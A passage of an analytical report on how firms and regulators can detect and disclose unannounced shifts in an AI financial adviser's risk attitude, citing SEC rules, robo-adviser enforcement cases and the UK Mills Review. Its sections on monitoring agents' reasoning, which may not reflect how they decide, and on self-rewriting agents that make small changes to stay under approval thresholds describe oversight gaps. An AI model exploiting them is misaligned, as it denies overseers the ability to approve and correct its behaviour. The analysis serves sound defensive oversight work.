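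On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, which again cover emerging technologies. Examiners will check whether an investment's volatility, time horizon and costs fit the client, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). They will also look at advisers that have changed their business models. A firm that replaces its human advisers with an AI adviser may therefore attract attention, but one that only moves to a newer language model probably will not. Examiners will also review how brokers evaluate reasonably available alternatives, and could ask why a broker's AI tool no longer preferred the 52% portfolio.

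*Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026), however, reports the law firm Morrison Foerster's view that examiners concentrated in 2026 on what firms claimed about their AI, and in 2027 will concentrate more on how firms defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks, such as faked voices. The examiners also plan to use AI tools themselves. By using these tools to compare thousands of recommendations by date, they could find a shift in risk attitude that nobody would notice by reading individual client files.

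InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners are asking how firms train and supervise employees who use AI, and that they may also ask for archived prompts. It warns that employees can now build their own AI tools in a weekend. Such a tool could affect clients' advice without going through the firm's approval process. As of November, the SEC had not announced any penalties over employees' use of AI.

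In a July survey, 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025 (Almazora, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*, 2026). But the SEC projects in its budget request that it will examine about 11% of investment advisers, down from 15% (Bureaucracy Times, *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds*, 2026). At that rate, an adviser would wait about nine years between examinations on average, and a supplier that replaced the adviser's model twice a year would make about 18 updates in that time.

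### Fixing the version and retesting changes

Change control starts with fixing the version of everything that can alter the advice, including the model, the firm's instructions, any fine-tuning or steering, the data sources, and the settings for randomness and reasoning. If the firm fixes only the model's name, an employee can still change the adviser's risk attitude by editing the instructions.

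Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe a system for institutional investors in which 44 AI agents forecast returns, build portfolios and criticise each other's work. They fix the model version during each review cycle and document the version and settings each agent uses. To control version drift (changes in behaviour between model versions), they also recommend retesting agents with a fixed set of tests and archiving the prompts, outputs and model identifiers behind each decision.

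A portfolio can depend heavily on a model's judgement. In a March 2026 run reported by Ang and colleagues, a language model reviewed several return forecasts for large US companies' shares and cut the blended estimate from 7.9% to 6.8%, mainly because share prices looked high. Under Merton's formula, with risk aversion of 3 and volatility of 16%, that 1.1-point cut lowers the share in stocks by about 14 percentage points. A new version of the model that left the estimate at 7.9% could therefore change the stock allocation by more than the 13-point shift for the 58-year-old. The effect would be smaller in Ang and colleagues' own system, which combines 21 ways of building a portfolio.

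A firm can check automatically that nobody has altered the approved instructions. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes storing a hash of them, which is a short code calculated from the text. Altering even one character almost certainly changes the code. The system recalculates the hash whenever a high-risk agent runs and suspends the agent if the codes differ. A similar check on stored model settings could have caught the changes that Wu allegedly made. Checking the instructions would not catch a change on the supplier's side, because the firm's text would be the same.

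To look for hidden changes, the firm can test the model every day. Suppose it asks for 5 recommendations for each of 20 fixed client profiles and compares their average with that of a large stored sample from the approved version. If replies for each profile have a standard deviation of 15 points, the daily average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With an alarm set at 4.5 points in either direction, the firm would get roughly one false alarm a year. It would have about a 63% chance of detecting a 5-point shift on the first day and about a 95% chance within three days. A 13-point shift would almost certainly set off the alarm on the first day.

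The daily test could still miss a change that affects only a few profiles, so it should supplement the full test battery, which the firm runs before adopting any planned change.

### Suspending an adviser until it passes again

Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new version of the underlying model. The firm would discard the old monitoring baseline, validate the agent again and restore it only if it passed. They allow no exceptions for agents in the top two of their three risk tiers.

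Immediate suspension makes sense when the supplier has changed the model that clients are using. It is less useful when the supplier has released a new version but still offers the old one, because the firm can keep advising clients with the old version while it tests the new one. The firm should reserve suspension for changes that reach clients before testing and for versions that fail the tests.

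The risk tiers also fit AI advisers badly. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate an agent's score as follows:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (access to tools)

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and access to tools up to 20. An AI adviser that has an impact of 10 and trades without human review scores at least 30, which puts it in the top tier. If a person must approve every action, autonomy is 1 and the score cannot exceed 14, which puts the adviser in the lowest tier (below 15.2).

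An AI adviser that recommends 65% in stocks and waits for the client to press "accept" could therefore end up in the lowest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj may have been thinking of approval by trained staff, but they do not specify this in their definition. A client's approval is a weak safeguard because the client came to the adviser for help with the decision. In the lowest tier, the firm would check the supplier's version weekly instead of hourly and could waive revalidation. If 1,000 clients received advice each week, most could get the new version's recommendations before anyone noticed the update.

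Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose monitoring the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. Software converts the text into numbers and measures how far the recent average has moved from an approved baseline. In their simulation, the method flagged all seven agents whose reasoning they had changed and none of the ten others. But the simulation used synthetic data with a large built-in change, not output from real language models.

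This method could easily miss a shift in risk attitude. The reasoning "A moderate investor approaching retirement needs some growth" could accompany a recommendation of either 52% or 65%, so it might hardly change when the allocation does. Narayanan and Nagaraj also caution that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. For an AI adviser, tracking the recommended allocations is simpler and more direct.

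### Sign-off and systems that rewrite themselves

Someone who does not benefit from the release should approve it in writing, using a threshold set before the test. The record should include the purpose of the update and the measured change in recommendations. Approval can become a formality, especially when a reviewer with little time receives a long, well-written report. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring an investment committee to record its response each time the system flags a departure from policy. A firm could ask the same of whoever approves an update to an AI adviser.

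The system that Ang and colleagues describe is harder to sign off because one of its agents can rewrite the others' instructions and code. After each rebalancing, this agent compares past forecasts with actual returns over three years, looks for weaknesses and makes changes. A person must approve changes above a materiality threshold, but the system can make smaller ones without approval. It logs every change and cannot edit the client's investment policy.

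Changes that are each too small to need approval can add up to a large one. Suppose the approval threshold is a 2-percentage-point change in the recommended stock allocation, and the agent makes a change each quarter that adds 1.5 points. After nine changes, the allocation has risen from 52% to 65.5% without anyone approving it. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change from the last version a person approved, rather than from the version just before it. The second change would then need approval, because it would bring the total to 3 points.

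The agent's evidence is also weak. With volatility of 16%, an average return over three years has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. After three good years, the agent could easily raise its forecasts because returns had exceeded them, making the adviser more optimistic just as share prices were high. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that it will take time to learn whether these changes improve performance. Until then, a firm giving advice to the public should require human approval for any automatic change that can affect return forecasts or risk limits.

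### Rollback and notice from the supplier

Rollback means returning to the last approved version. The firm needs that version's instructions, settings and data, as well as access to the model, and it should practise switching back before an emergency. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the firm cannot roll back, and Ang and colleagues point out that nobody can exactly reproduce the recommendations that model gave. The firm should therefore keep a simpler robo-adviser or enough human advisers available to take over.

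Switching back does not change the portfolios that clients already hold. Suppose the firm discovers a 13-point shift after two weeks, during which 2,000 clients with $50,000 each received and followed the new advice. Together they hold $13 million more in stocks than the old version would have recommended. If the firm recorded which version made each recommendation, it can find these clients and review their portfolios. Otherwise, it may have to review everyone who received advice around that time. Selling the extra stocks could leave some clients owing tax, so the firm should not reverse every trade automatically.

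To avoid an emergency, the firm should require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model. A small advisory firm may have little power to negotiate this, and the notice might describe better coding or faster answers without mentioning investment advice. The supplier may never have measured the model's risk attitude. The firm should therefore ask above all that the supplier keep both versions available long enough for the firm to run its own tests and correct any fault before moving clients to the new one.

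## Telling clients about a change: disclosure duties and the robo-adviser cases

A firm that discovers that its AI adviser's risk attitude has shifted must decide what to tell clients and when. No US rule specifically requires an investment adviser to announce a new language model. But the firm must describe its business in writing, keep that description accurate and tell clients about anything important to the relationship. Since 2018, the SEC has enforced these duties against several robo-advisers, including Betterment, which changed its software without telling clients.

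### The brochure, the relationship summary and their deadlines

An investment adviser registers by filing Form ADV. Part 1 is mainly for regulators. Part 2A, known as the brochure, describes the firm in plain English, and clients receive it by the time they sign up. It covers 18 topics, including fees, conflicts of interest and investment methods.

Item 8 of the brochure, on investment methods and the risk of loss, comes closest to covering an AI adviser's risk attitude. The SEC's *Amendments to Form ADV* (2010), which introduced the current brochure, requires a firm to explain the material risks of each significant method it uses, with more detail if those risks are unusual. A method is significant if the firm uses it for more than a small portion of its clients' assets, so an AI adviser that serves most clients qualifies. The firm should probably explain that its recommendations can change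 when the supplier replaces the model.

Item 8 does not require the firm to state how much risk its adviser takes for a typical client. A firm could write that its AI adviser "matches each portfolio to the client's goals and risk tolerance", and that sentence would be about as accurate whether the adviser put 65% or 52% of the 58-year-old client's portfolio in stocks.

A firm must update its brochure within 90 days of the end of its financial year, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Updating Form ADV* (2022). If anything in the brochure becomes materially inaccurate before then, the firm must correct it promptly, generally within 30 days. It does not always have to send clients the correction, as ACA Group's *Reviewing the Form ADV* explains. Between annual updates, it generally has to send a new brochure only if the change concerns its disciplinary record. It can tell clients about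 other material changes in its yearly mailing, which is due within 120 days of the financial year-end and may be just a summary with an offer of the full brochure (RIA Compliance Consultants' *Delivery of Form ADV Part 2A*).

Suppose a supplier's update raises the client's recommended allocation on 1 June, and the firm's financial year ends in December. The brochure rules alone would let the firm wait until 30 April to tell the client, almost 11 months later. But the SEC's position is that an adviser, as a fiduciary, must also keep clients informed of any material information that could affect the relationship, and it does not have to wait for the brochure to do so.

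Part 2B of the form describes the people who give the advice. A firm that assigns a client a new human adviser usually has to supply that person's education, work history and disciplinary record. The form has no equivalent for a language model, so a firm can replace the model behind every recommendation without sending clients a new supplement.

Retail clients also receive Form CRS, a short relationship summary that brokers must provide too. A firm must update it whenever it becomes materially inaccurate, but no annual update is required, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Considerations for Advisers in Preparing Form ADV Annual Updating Amendments* (2026). The firm must tell existing clients about the change within 60 days of the deadline for the update, much sooner than the brochure's yearly mailing. But the summary covers only basics such as services, fees and conflicts, and few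 firms would include anything in it that a shift in risk attitude could make false.

### Section 206 and what counts as material

Section 206 of the Advisers Act bans advisers from defrauding or deceiving clients. The ban covers silence about material facts as well as false statements, because an adviser is a fiduciary. Section 206(4) is the basis for the SEC's rules on advertising and compliance procedures. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is enough to breach Section 206(2) or 206(4).

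Section 207, which covers false statements and omissions in filings such as the brochure, would be harder to use. It applies only to wilful conduct, and a federal appeals court held in *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019) that a careless omission is not wilful. A firm that never noticed a shift might therefore breach Section 206(2) but probably not Section 207.

Clients usually depend on the SEC to enforce Section 206, because the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that the section gives them no right to sue for damages.

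A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable client would consider it important, given the "total mix" of information available. Some commenters on the proposed brochure rules asked for a clearer definition, but in its 2010 release the SEC declined to set a fixed threshold because materiality depends on the circumstances.

### The staff's 2017 guidance on algorithms

In 2017, SEC staff suggested what robo-advisers should explain to clients who may never speak to a person. The law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted the guidance in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The suggestions included:

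- what the algorithm does, and its assumptions and limitations
- the particular risks of relying on it
- when the firm might override it
- any outside company's part in developing, managing or owning it
- how closely people oversee individual accounts
- how the firm uses a client's answers.

Risk attitude fits best among the disclosed assumptions, but a firm that uses a language model would have to estimate it from tests and revise the description whenever a new version gave different results.

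The staff also suggested that firms consider a written policy on telling clients about changes to the code "that may materially affect their portfolios". No other US text comes as close to covering an unannounced shift, but it is only a suggestion. A firm could also argue that it changed no code when its supplier replaced the model, though this is not very convincing because the staff also suggested overseeing any outside company that develops the code.

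An article in the National Law Review questioned the emphasis on algorithms, arguing that the term is very broad, that traditional advisers have long relied on technology too, and that one might as well ask firms to disclose the risk of *not* using it. This is a fair objection to disclosing only that "we use an algorithm", since a client learns almost nothing from that. It is a much weaker objection to telling clients about a change, because they may care about a 13-point increase in their stock allocation whether a person or a program caused it.

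### Wealthfront and Hedgeable

The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. Like the later firms, both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells a fund that has fallen in value and buys a similar one, letting the client use the loss to reduce their taxes while keeping much the same portfolio. The client loses this benefit, at least for a time, if they buy the same or a substantially identical fund within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients for more than three years that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it did not, and at least 31% of the accounts in the service had some wash sales, though these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. The firm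 paid $250,000, partly for other faults such as its handling of paid referrals.

Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, published a comparison of its clients' returns with those of two competitors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) reports that the firm counted only 22 accounts in one year and 38 in the next, and left out 1,104 accounts. The firm also advertised a return of 4.2% a year when 4.2% was the total for two years. It paid a penalty of $80,000.

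One of Hedgeable's errors is especially relevant to firms that rely on a supplier's model. Hedgeable, which could see a competitor's model only from the outside, estimated the competitor's returns by opening an account on its website and copying the recommended portfolio. When the competitor later changed the weights of its risk categories, Hedgeable did not adjust its copy and kept publishing the figures.

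### Schwab and Ally Invest

Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analysis showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in gains and interest.

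In its response, *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, Charles Schwab defended cash as a key part of any sound investment strategy and wrote that it did not hide the revenue it earned. Holding cash may well be sound, but the SEC's complaint was that Schwab set the amount of cash to make money for itself and gave clients an investment reason for it.

From 2019, Ally Invest similarly kept 30% of each portfolio in cash for clients whose accounts had no advisory fee, partly to replace the lost fees. It did not adequately disclose this conflict until August 2025. It also wrote in its brochure that it managed portfolios based on Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk against return. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), it used the theory only for the 70% not held in cash.

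Ally Invest paid $500,000 to settle with the SEC. The law firm Manatt notes in *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* that the SEC made no finding on whether investors were harmed. A firm therefore can't assume it is safe to keep quiet about a shift in its AI adviser's risk attitude until the market falls and clients lose money.

A firm that uses an AI adviser could easily repeat the mistaken claim about theory. Suppose a robo-adviser starts using a language model to choose the share in stocks and keeps its optimiser only to pick funds. If the firm leaves "based on Modern Portfolio Theory" in its brochure, it will make much the same claim as Ally Invest did.

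### Betterment's unannounced software change

Betterment, a robo-adviser, also offered tax-loss harvesting. Its software generally checked every account for losses on each trading day. In January 2016, because it could handle only so much client trading, the firm split its clients into two groups and checked each group on alternate days. This can reduce the benefit, because a price may dip and recover between checks. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the firm did not analyse the likely effect on clients at the time and did not notify them.

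Betterment's marketing still described daily checks. A white paper on its website included hypothetical results that assumed them, and after each harvest Betterment emailed clients to say that the service worked for them every day. It removed these claims gradually, but some remained when it returned to daily checks in April 2019.

The SEC found two other kinds of fault. Some clients combined Betterment's portfolio with an outside manager's portfolio that used the same funds. Betterment's software skipped some harvests to avoid wash sales between the two. This was sensible, but the firm had not told clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax benefits. Separately, two coding errors switched off harvesting for clients who had turned it on.

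| Fault | Period | Accounts that lost benefits | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on alternate days | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limit on combined portfolios | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

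Clients lost roughly $4 million, and Betterment paid a $9 million penalty that was to go to those affected. The firm said that the coding issues involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested and that it expected the median payout to be under $100, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023).

The change to alternate days closely resembles an unannounced shift. The firm changed its software for operational reasons, did not measure the effect on clients and left its old description in place. A firm that moves its AI adviser to a cheaper language model could easily do the same.

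Betterment discovered both coding errors only because somebody outside the firm asked about them. An attentive client can notice a missing tax benefit, but the 58-year-old is unlikely to question a recommendation of 65% in stocks because it looks normal. A firm with an AI adviser should therefore not count on clients to find the adviser's faults.

In 2016, Betterment had no procedure for checking its disclosures against changes to its algorithms. In July 2017, it adopted one that required its chief compliance officer, or a stand-in, to decide whether a software change called for new disclosures. Inaccurate claims still remained for almost two more years, partly because the firm lacked adequate procedures to make sure its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other. Keeping disclosures accurate is harder for a firm that buys its model, because the engineers who change the model work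 for another company.

Betterment also tried to protect itself by adding a contract clause in July 2018 saying it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. It did not notify existing clients, who were supposed to check the website for changes. The SEC treated Betterment's failure to give notice of material contract changes as a breach of fiduciary duty. An advisory firm would therefore gain little by adding "recommendations may vary between model versions" to its terms without telling clients.

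### Whether a 13-point rise is material

If stocks fell by 30%, the move from 52% to 65% stocks would cost the 58-year-old an extra $1,950, about 26 times the average loss from Betterment's change to alternate days. The comparison is imperfect because Betterment's clients received less than the firm had promised, whereas extra stocks also raise the client's expected return. But a change can be important to a client even if it isn't bad news, and someone close to retirement would probably want to know that their adviser now recommends a quarter more stocks for people like them.

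The firm stated the 65% figure in its recommendation but did not tell either returning or new clients that the advice had changed only because the model had. Its best reply is that it hid nothing, since the figure was there to read. That has some force for a client who remembers the 52% recommendation from March, but that client would naturally assume that the adviser had learned something about the market or about them. A new client in June would have no earlier figure for comparison.

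The firm might also argue that a 13-point difference is ordinary variation. If single replies have a standard deviation of 15 points, two replies from the same version will differ by at least 13 points about 54% of the time. This defence would be awkward, because a reasonable client would also want to know that asking twice could produce such different advice. The average recommendation has also moved by 13 points, so the variation does not make the shift harmless.

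A confirmed 13-point rise in the average is very likely material. It is much more doubtful that a 2-point rise, which would put another $1,000 in stocks, is material. Because there is no official threshold, a firm should set its own, record its reasons, and apply the threshold to the total change since its last notice to clients.

### When the firm has never described its adviser's risk attitude

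In all these cases, the SEC could compare what the firm had said with what its software or staff had done. If a firm has never described its AI adviser's risk attitude, a shift in that attitude may not make any of the firm's statements false.

The firm could still be liable for an omission, because Section 206 requires a fiduciary to disclose material facts even if nobody asks. The robo-adviser cases give only limited support for such a claim. Schwab and Ally Invest left out facts about their own profits. Betterment left out the limit on combined portfolios, but it had also given some clients a notice suggesting that harvesting would work as before. None of the cases rested only on a firm's silence about a change that neither earned it money nor contradicted its earlier statements.

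The SEC may not be eager to bring the first such case. Under its current chair, Paul Atkins, all but one of its actions for breach of fiduciary duty have been based on undisclosed conflicts of interest rather than the broader duty of care, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges With Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. The SEC is therefore more likely to bring a case over a shift towards stocks if the shift also raises the firm's fees.

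The cases also give firms a reason to be vague. Examiners can check a firm's portfolios against a published average stock allocation of 47% to 57% for moderate clients, but a promise of "personalised portfolios" gives them no figure to check. The SEC's brochure instructions limit this vagueness by requiring facts specific enough for clients to understand the firm's practices, but they do not require an average allocation.

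In March 2024, the SEC also settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had falsely advertised that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. These firms claimed AI abilities they lacked, whereas a firm with an undisclosed shift has a working AI adviser but hasn't told clients that its risk attitude changed. The SEC can disprove an invented ability fairly easily, but it would need test results or old recommendations to prove a shift.

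### Disclosing a shift that nobody has measured

A firm that has not tested its adviser cannot tell clients how much the advice has changed, but it can disclose that it relies on a supplier's model, that the supplier may replace the model, and that the firm does not test each new version. Embarrassment at disclosing the lack of testing might lead an honest firm to start.

A firm can fairly warn clients that "our model may change" before a change happens. Once the firm knows that the model has changed and is recommending more stocks, that warning is misleading because it presents a fact as a possibility. Betterment made a similar mistake when it emailed clients about one of its coding errors. It told them they may have missed some tax-loss harvests in 2018, although it had determined that the error lasted nearly three years.

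If firms have to disclose only the shifts they know about, a firm that never tests has less to disclose than a careful one. The compliance rule partly corrects this incentive, because it makes inadequate procedures a violation in themselves. The SEC faulted Betterment both for inaccurate claims and for having no procedure to assess how a coding change could affect its disclosures. It could make the same case against a firm that replaced its language model without checking whether its disclosures were still true.

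It is less clear whether a firm that tested properly but missed a shift has broken Section 206. Betterment's coding errors give some guidance, because the SEC counted losses that clients suffered before the firm knew about the errors. But those clients had turned on a service that the software then failed to provide. A client who asks for suitable advice and receives a 65% stock allocation can't point to such a clear promise, and a firm that took reasonable care has a good defense to a negligence charge.

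With test results, the firm could write a useful notice. It could tell clients that it changed its model in June, that the average stock allocation it recommends to moderate clients rose from 52% to 65%, and that neither the client's answers nor the firm's market forecast caused the rise. It could also say how much more a typical client would lose if stocks fell by 30%, and how to keep the old allocation.

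### Whether telling clients would help them

The SEC argues that clients need disclosure to choose an adviser and to decide whether to stay. But the 58-year-old who has to repay $20,000 of a mortgage next year might well read the notice and still keep the portfolio with 52% in stocks. Disclosure can also help clients who never read it. A firm has to measure the shift to write the notice, and its compliance staff have to talk to whoever manages the model. Brochures are public, so examiners, journalists and competitors can compare them.

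One objection to relying on a notice is that few clients would understand it or act on it. The SEC staff acknowledged in 2017 that clients are unlikely to read dense disclosures, and suggested pop-up boxes and explanations before sign-up. Better design would help clients read the notice more than it would help them judge the change. Many people use an adviser because they cannot tell whether 52% or 65% in stocks is right for them, and a notice that leaves the decision to them does not solve that problem. During a rising market, some would welcome an increase in their stock allocation.

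Vague notices are even less useful. In January 2019, Betterment told clients with combined portfolios that its earlier materials may not have made the effect on their tax benefits obvious. It did not tell them whether they had lost anything or how much, so they had little reason to act. Notices would also lose their effect if a firm sent one for every update, including updates that changed nobody's advice.

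Suppose the firm sends a clear notice to all 100,000 clients in the earlier example, and one in ten chooses to return to the old 52% allocation. If stocks then fall by 30%, the other 90,000 will together lose about $175 million more than they would have under the old allocation. If the firm had said nothing, the extra loss across all 100,000 would have been $195 million. On these assumptions, disclosure would prevent only a tenth of the extra loss, though some of the 90,000 might have thought it over and accepted the risk.

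The firm could do better by leaving existing clients at 52% until they agree to move, so that someone who never opens the email keeps the portfolio they originally accepted. If the new version's advice is better, clients who don't respond will miss out on it, so the firm should find out why the advice changed before choosing the default. It also has to decide what to recommend to new clients, who have no earlier allocation to keep.

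The UK's Consumer Duty goes further than the US disclosure rules by requiring firms, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand the communications they receive. A firm could show its notice of the change to a few hundred clients and ask whether they now expect to hold more stocks or fewer, and how much they could lose. If most answered incorrectly, the firm would have to rewrite the notice before relying on it.

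## Proposals for regulating AI financial agents

In the US, no rule expressly requires a firm to check whether its AI adviser's risk attitude has changed. Regulators and scholars have proposed new ways to oversee AI that gives financial advice or acts on it. Few of these proposals were designed with risk attitude in mind, but some would make it more likely that somebody notices when the 58-year-old client's recommended share in stocks rises from 52% to 65%.

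### The SEC's withdrawn rule on conflicts of interest

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" for brokers and investment advisers. It would have covered almost any algorithm or model that a firm used to predict or guide investors' behaviour or results in its dealings with them. The rule would have required the firm to determine whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account. If that put the firm's interests ahead of its clients', the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

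Consumer advocates such as Better Markets supported the proposal. Trade groups for brokers and fund managers asked the SEC to drop it. Their best objection was that it was too broad, since the SEC's examples of what it covered included a spreadsheet that uses past returns to recommend an asset allocation. Hester Peirce, one of two commissioners who voted against the proposal, also objected that it abandoned disclosure, one of the SEC's main tools. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, and would have to issue a new one if it decided to act.

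The rule would have applied to an AI adviser that recommends 65% in stocks, but the firm would have tested it only for conflicts of interest. If the firm's stock and bond funds charge the same fees, the firm gains nothing from the shift toward stocks, and the new version would have passed. Even if the stock funds charge more, the model may have started recommending more stocks for reasons unrelated to fees, and the firm could have argued that the model never took the firm's interests into account.

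The proposal's testing and record-keeping duties would have been more useful here. Firms would have had to test a technology before first using it and before any material modification, and record the dates of both. An examiner could then have matched the jump in the client's recommendation to the arrival of a new model. But the SEC did not intend to treat routine software updates and minor performance improvements as material, and a firm might have treated its supplier's update as one of these.

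The director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management discussed AI agents in February 2026, but staff remarks create no duties for firms.

### The Mills Review

In the UK, the FCA's board instead asked Sheldon Mills, the executive responsible for delivering the Consumer Duty, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *The Mills Review* (2026), came out in July and draws on 140 written submissions. It describes five roles a person can have when working with AI and assesses how well the existing rules work for each. The table shows its assessments of the Consumer Duty and of the boundary between regulated advice and guidance.

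| The person's role | What the AI does | Consumer Duty | Advice boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works, with some questions about suitability | Becomes more complex |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Becomes more complex | Comes under pressure |
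| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Comes under pressure | May no longer match how people make decisions |

A client who reads a recommendation of 65% and decides whether to follow it is at the consultant stage, where Mills thinks the Consumer Duty still works well. But an AI's risk attitude can shift unannounced at any stage. The scale measures how much an AI does on its own, while catching a shift depends on how often the AI changes and whether anyone measures the effect.

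Elsewhere in the review, Mills comes very close to describing a shift in risk attitude. When an update changes how a widely used model behaves, each firm may see only "marginal signals, insufficient to prompt action", and clients across the market may suffer harm before anyone identifies the pattern.

Small firms are the most likely to have this problem. Suppose 200 firms use the same model and each advises 10 moderate clients a week. If recommendations have a standard deviation of 15 points, one firm's weekly average has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a 5-point rise would be hard to distinguish from normal weekly variation. The average across all 200 firms has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the same rise would be easy to detect.

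Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. He suggests collecting data such as complaints, prices and transactions, but does not mention recommended allocations. If the FCA collected those too, this could be the best of all the proposals at detecting a shift in risk attitude that affects many firms at once. Firms would have to supply timely, structured data, which would be harder for small firms. Mills also cautions that the FCA would need to set its tolerances carefully so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking.

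He also suggests that firms keep testing AI after they deploy it and have controls that detect when it moves outside expected bounds, because validation at a single point in time often handles drift badly. He suggests that the FCA and the PRA help firms develop model risk management that covers harm to customers. This could help protect clients of banks outside the scope of SS1/23.

The most urgent of Mills's seven main recommendations is a review of general-purpose chatbots that fall outside financial regulation, to be finished within three to six months, which would mean early January 2027 at the latest. The others include closer coordination between authorities, a larger FCA laboratory for studying AI models, common standards for identifying and authorising agents, and a public AI service to help people manage money.

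Mills does not recommend separate rules for AI. In his view, the existing duties were designed to work across different kinds of business and apply whatever technology a firm uses. Respondents wanted to know how to interpret those duties and did not ask for a different system. More than 20 frontier models came out while he was working on the review, so detailed rules could quickly become outdated.

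This conclusion is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Mills had largely ruled out the alternative in advance. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), which invited submissions in January, already described it as premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. Mills was also judging a framework he had helped to build.

*'An essential guiding light for firms'* (Sanders, 2026) reports that industry experts broadly welcomed the FCA's Mills Review. They disagreed more about how much guidance the FCA should give. In its submission, the trade body TheCityUK reported that some members wanted worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a problem. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms et al., 2026) stresses the review's finding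 that supervising one firm at a time will no longer be enough.

Greg Davies, a risk-profiling specialist, wants firms to have "auditable suitability logic", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. An auditor can read a robo-adviser's written rules, but would have to infer an AI adviser's logic from tests.

### The FCA's response and its examples of good practice

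Jessica Rusu of the FCA announced on 19 October that the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They include a framework for how agents identify themselves, what authority they have and who is accountable for them. The FCA gave no deadline for the framework.

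On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), its promised examples of good and poor practice. A committee of MPs had asked it for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and resilience to disruption, and add no new requirements.

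Some of the examples concern testing results across different groups of customers. A firm that followed them could catch the rise in the recommended share in stocks from 52% to 65%, provided it treated that share as one of the results to test.

The FCA also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. It accepts that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk framework, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. But it holds firms responsible for AI they buy, so they cannot rely on a supplier's reassurance alone.

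The examples may matter more than their status suggests. Lawyers expect the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings that it detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. A firm that had ignored a published example of poor practice would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But neither the examples nor the FCA's November statement on agentic AI requires a firm to measure risk attitude.

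### Building a fiduciary duty into the model

A firm's fiduciary duty applies to advice from a language model, but the model itself may not tend to act as a fiduciary would. In *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (2024), Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross treat financial advice as a test case for making language models trustworthy. They suggest that the long history of financial regulation could help teach a model what serving a client requires, because it records many of the ways advisers have failed their clients.

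*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, gives a procedure for building AI systems that act as fiduciaries. The designer identifies whom the system serves and what their best interests are, designs the system to serve those interests loyally and with suitable care, and then audits it.

A model trained this way should be less likely to push expensive funds. But it might not keep the client at 52%, because a loyal and careful adviser could recommend either portfolio. To catch the shift, the designer would have to define the client's interests much more precisely, for example by requiring the average recommendation for such a client to be between 47% and 57%.

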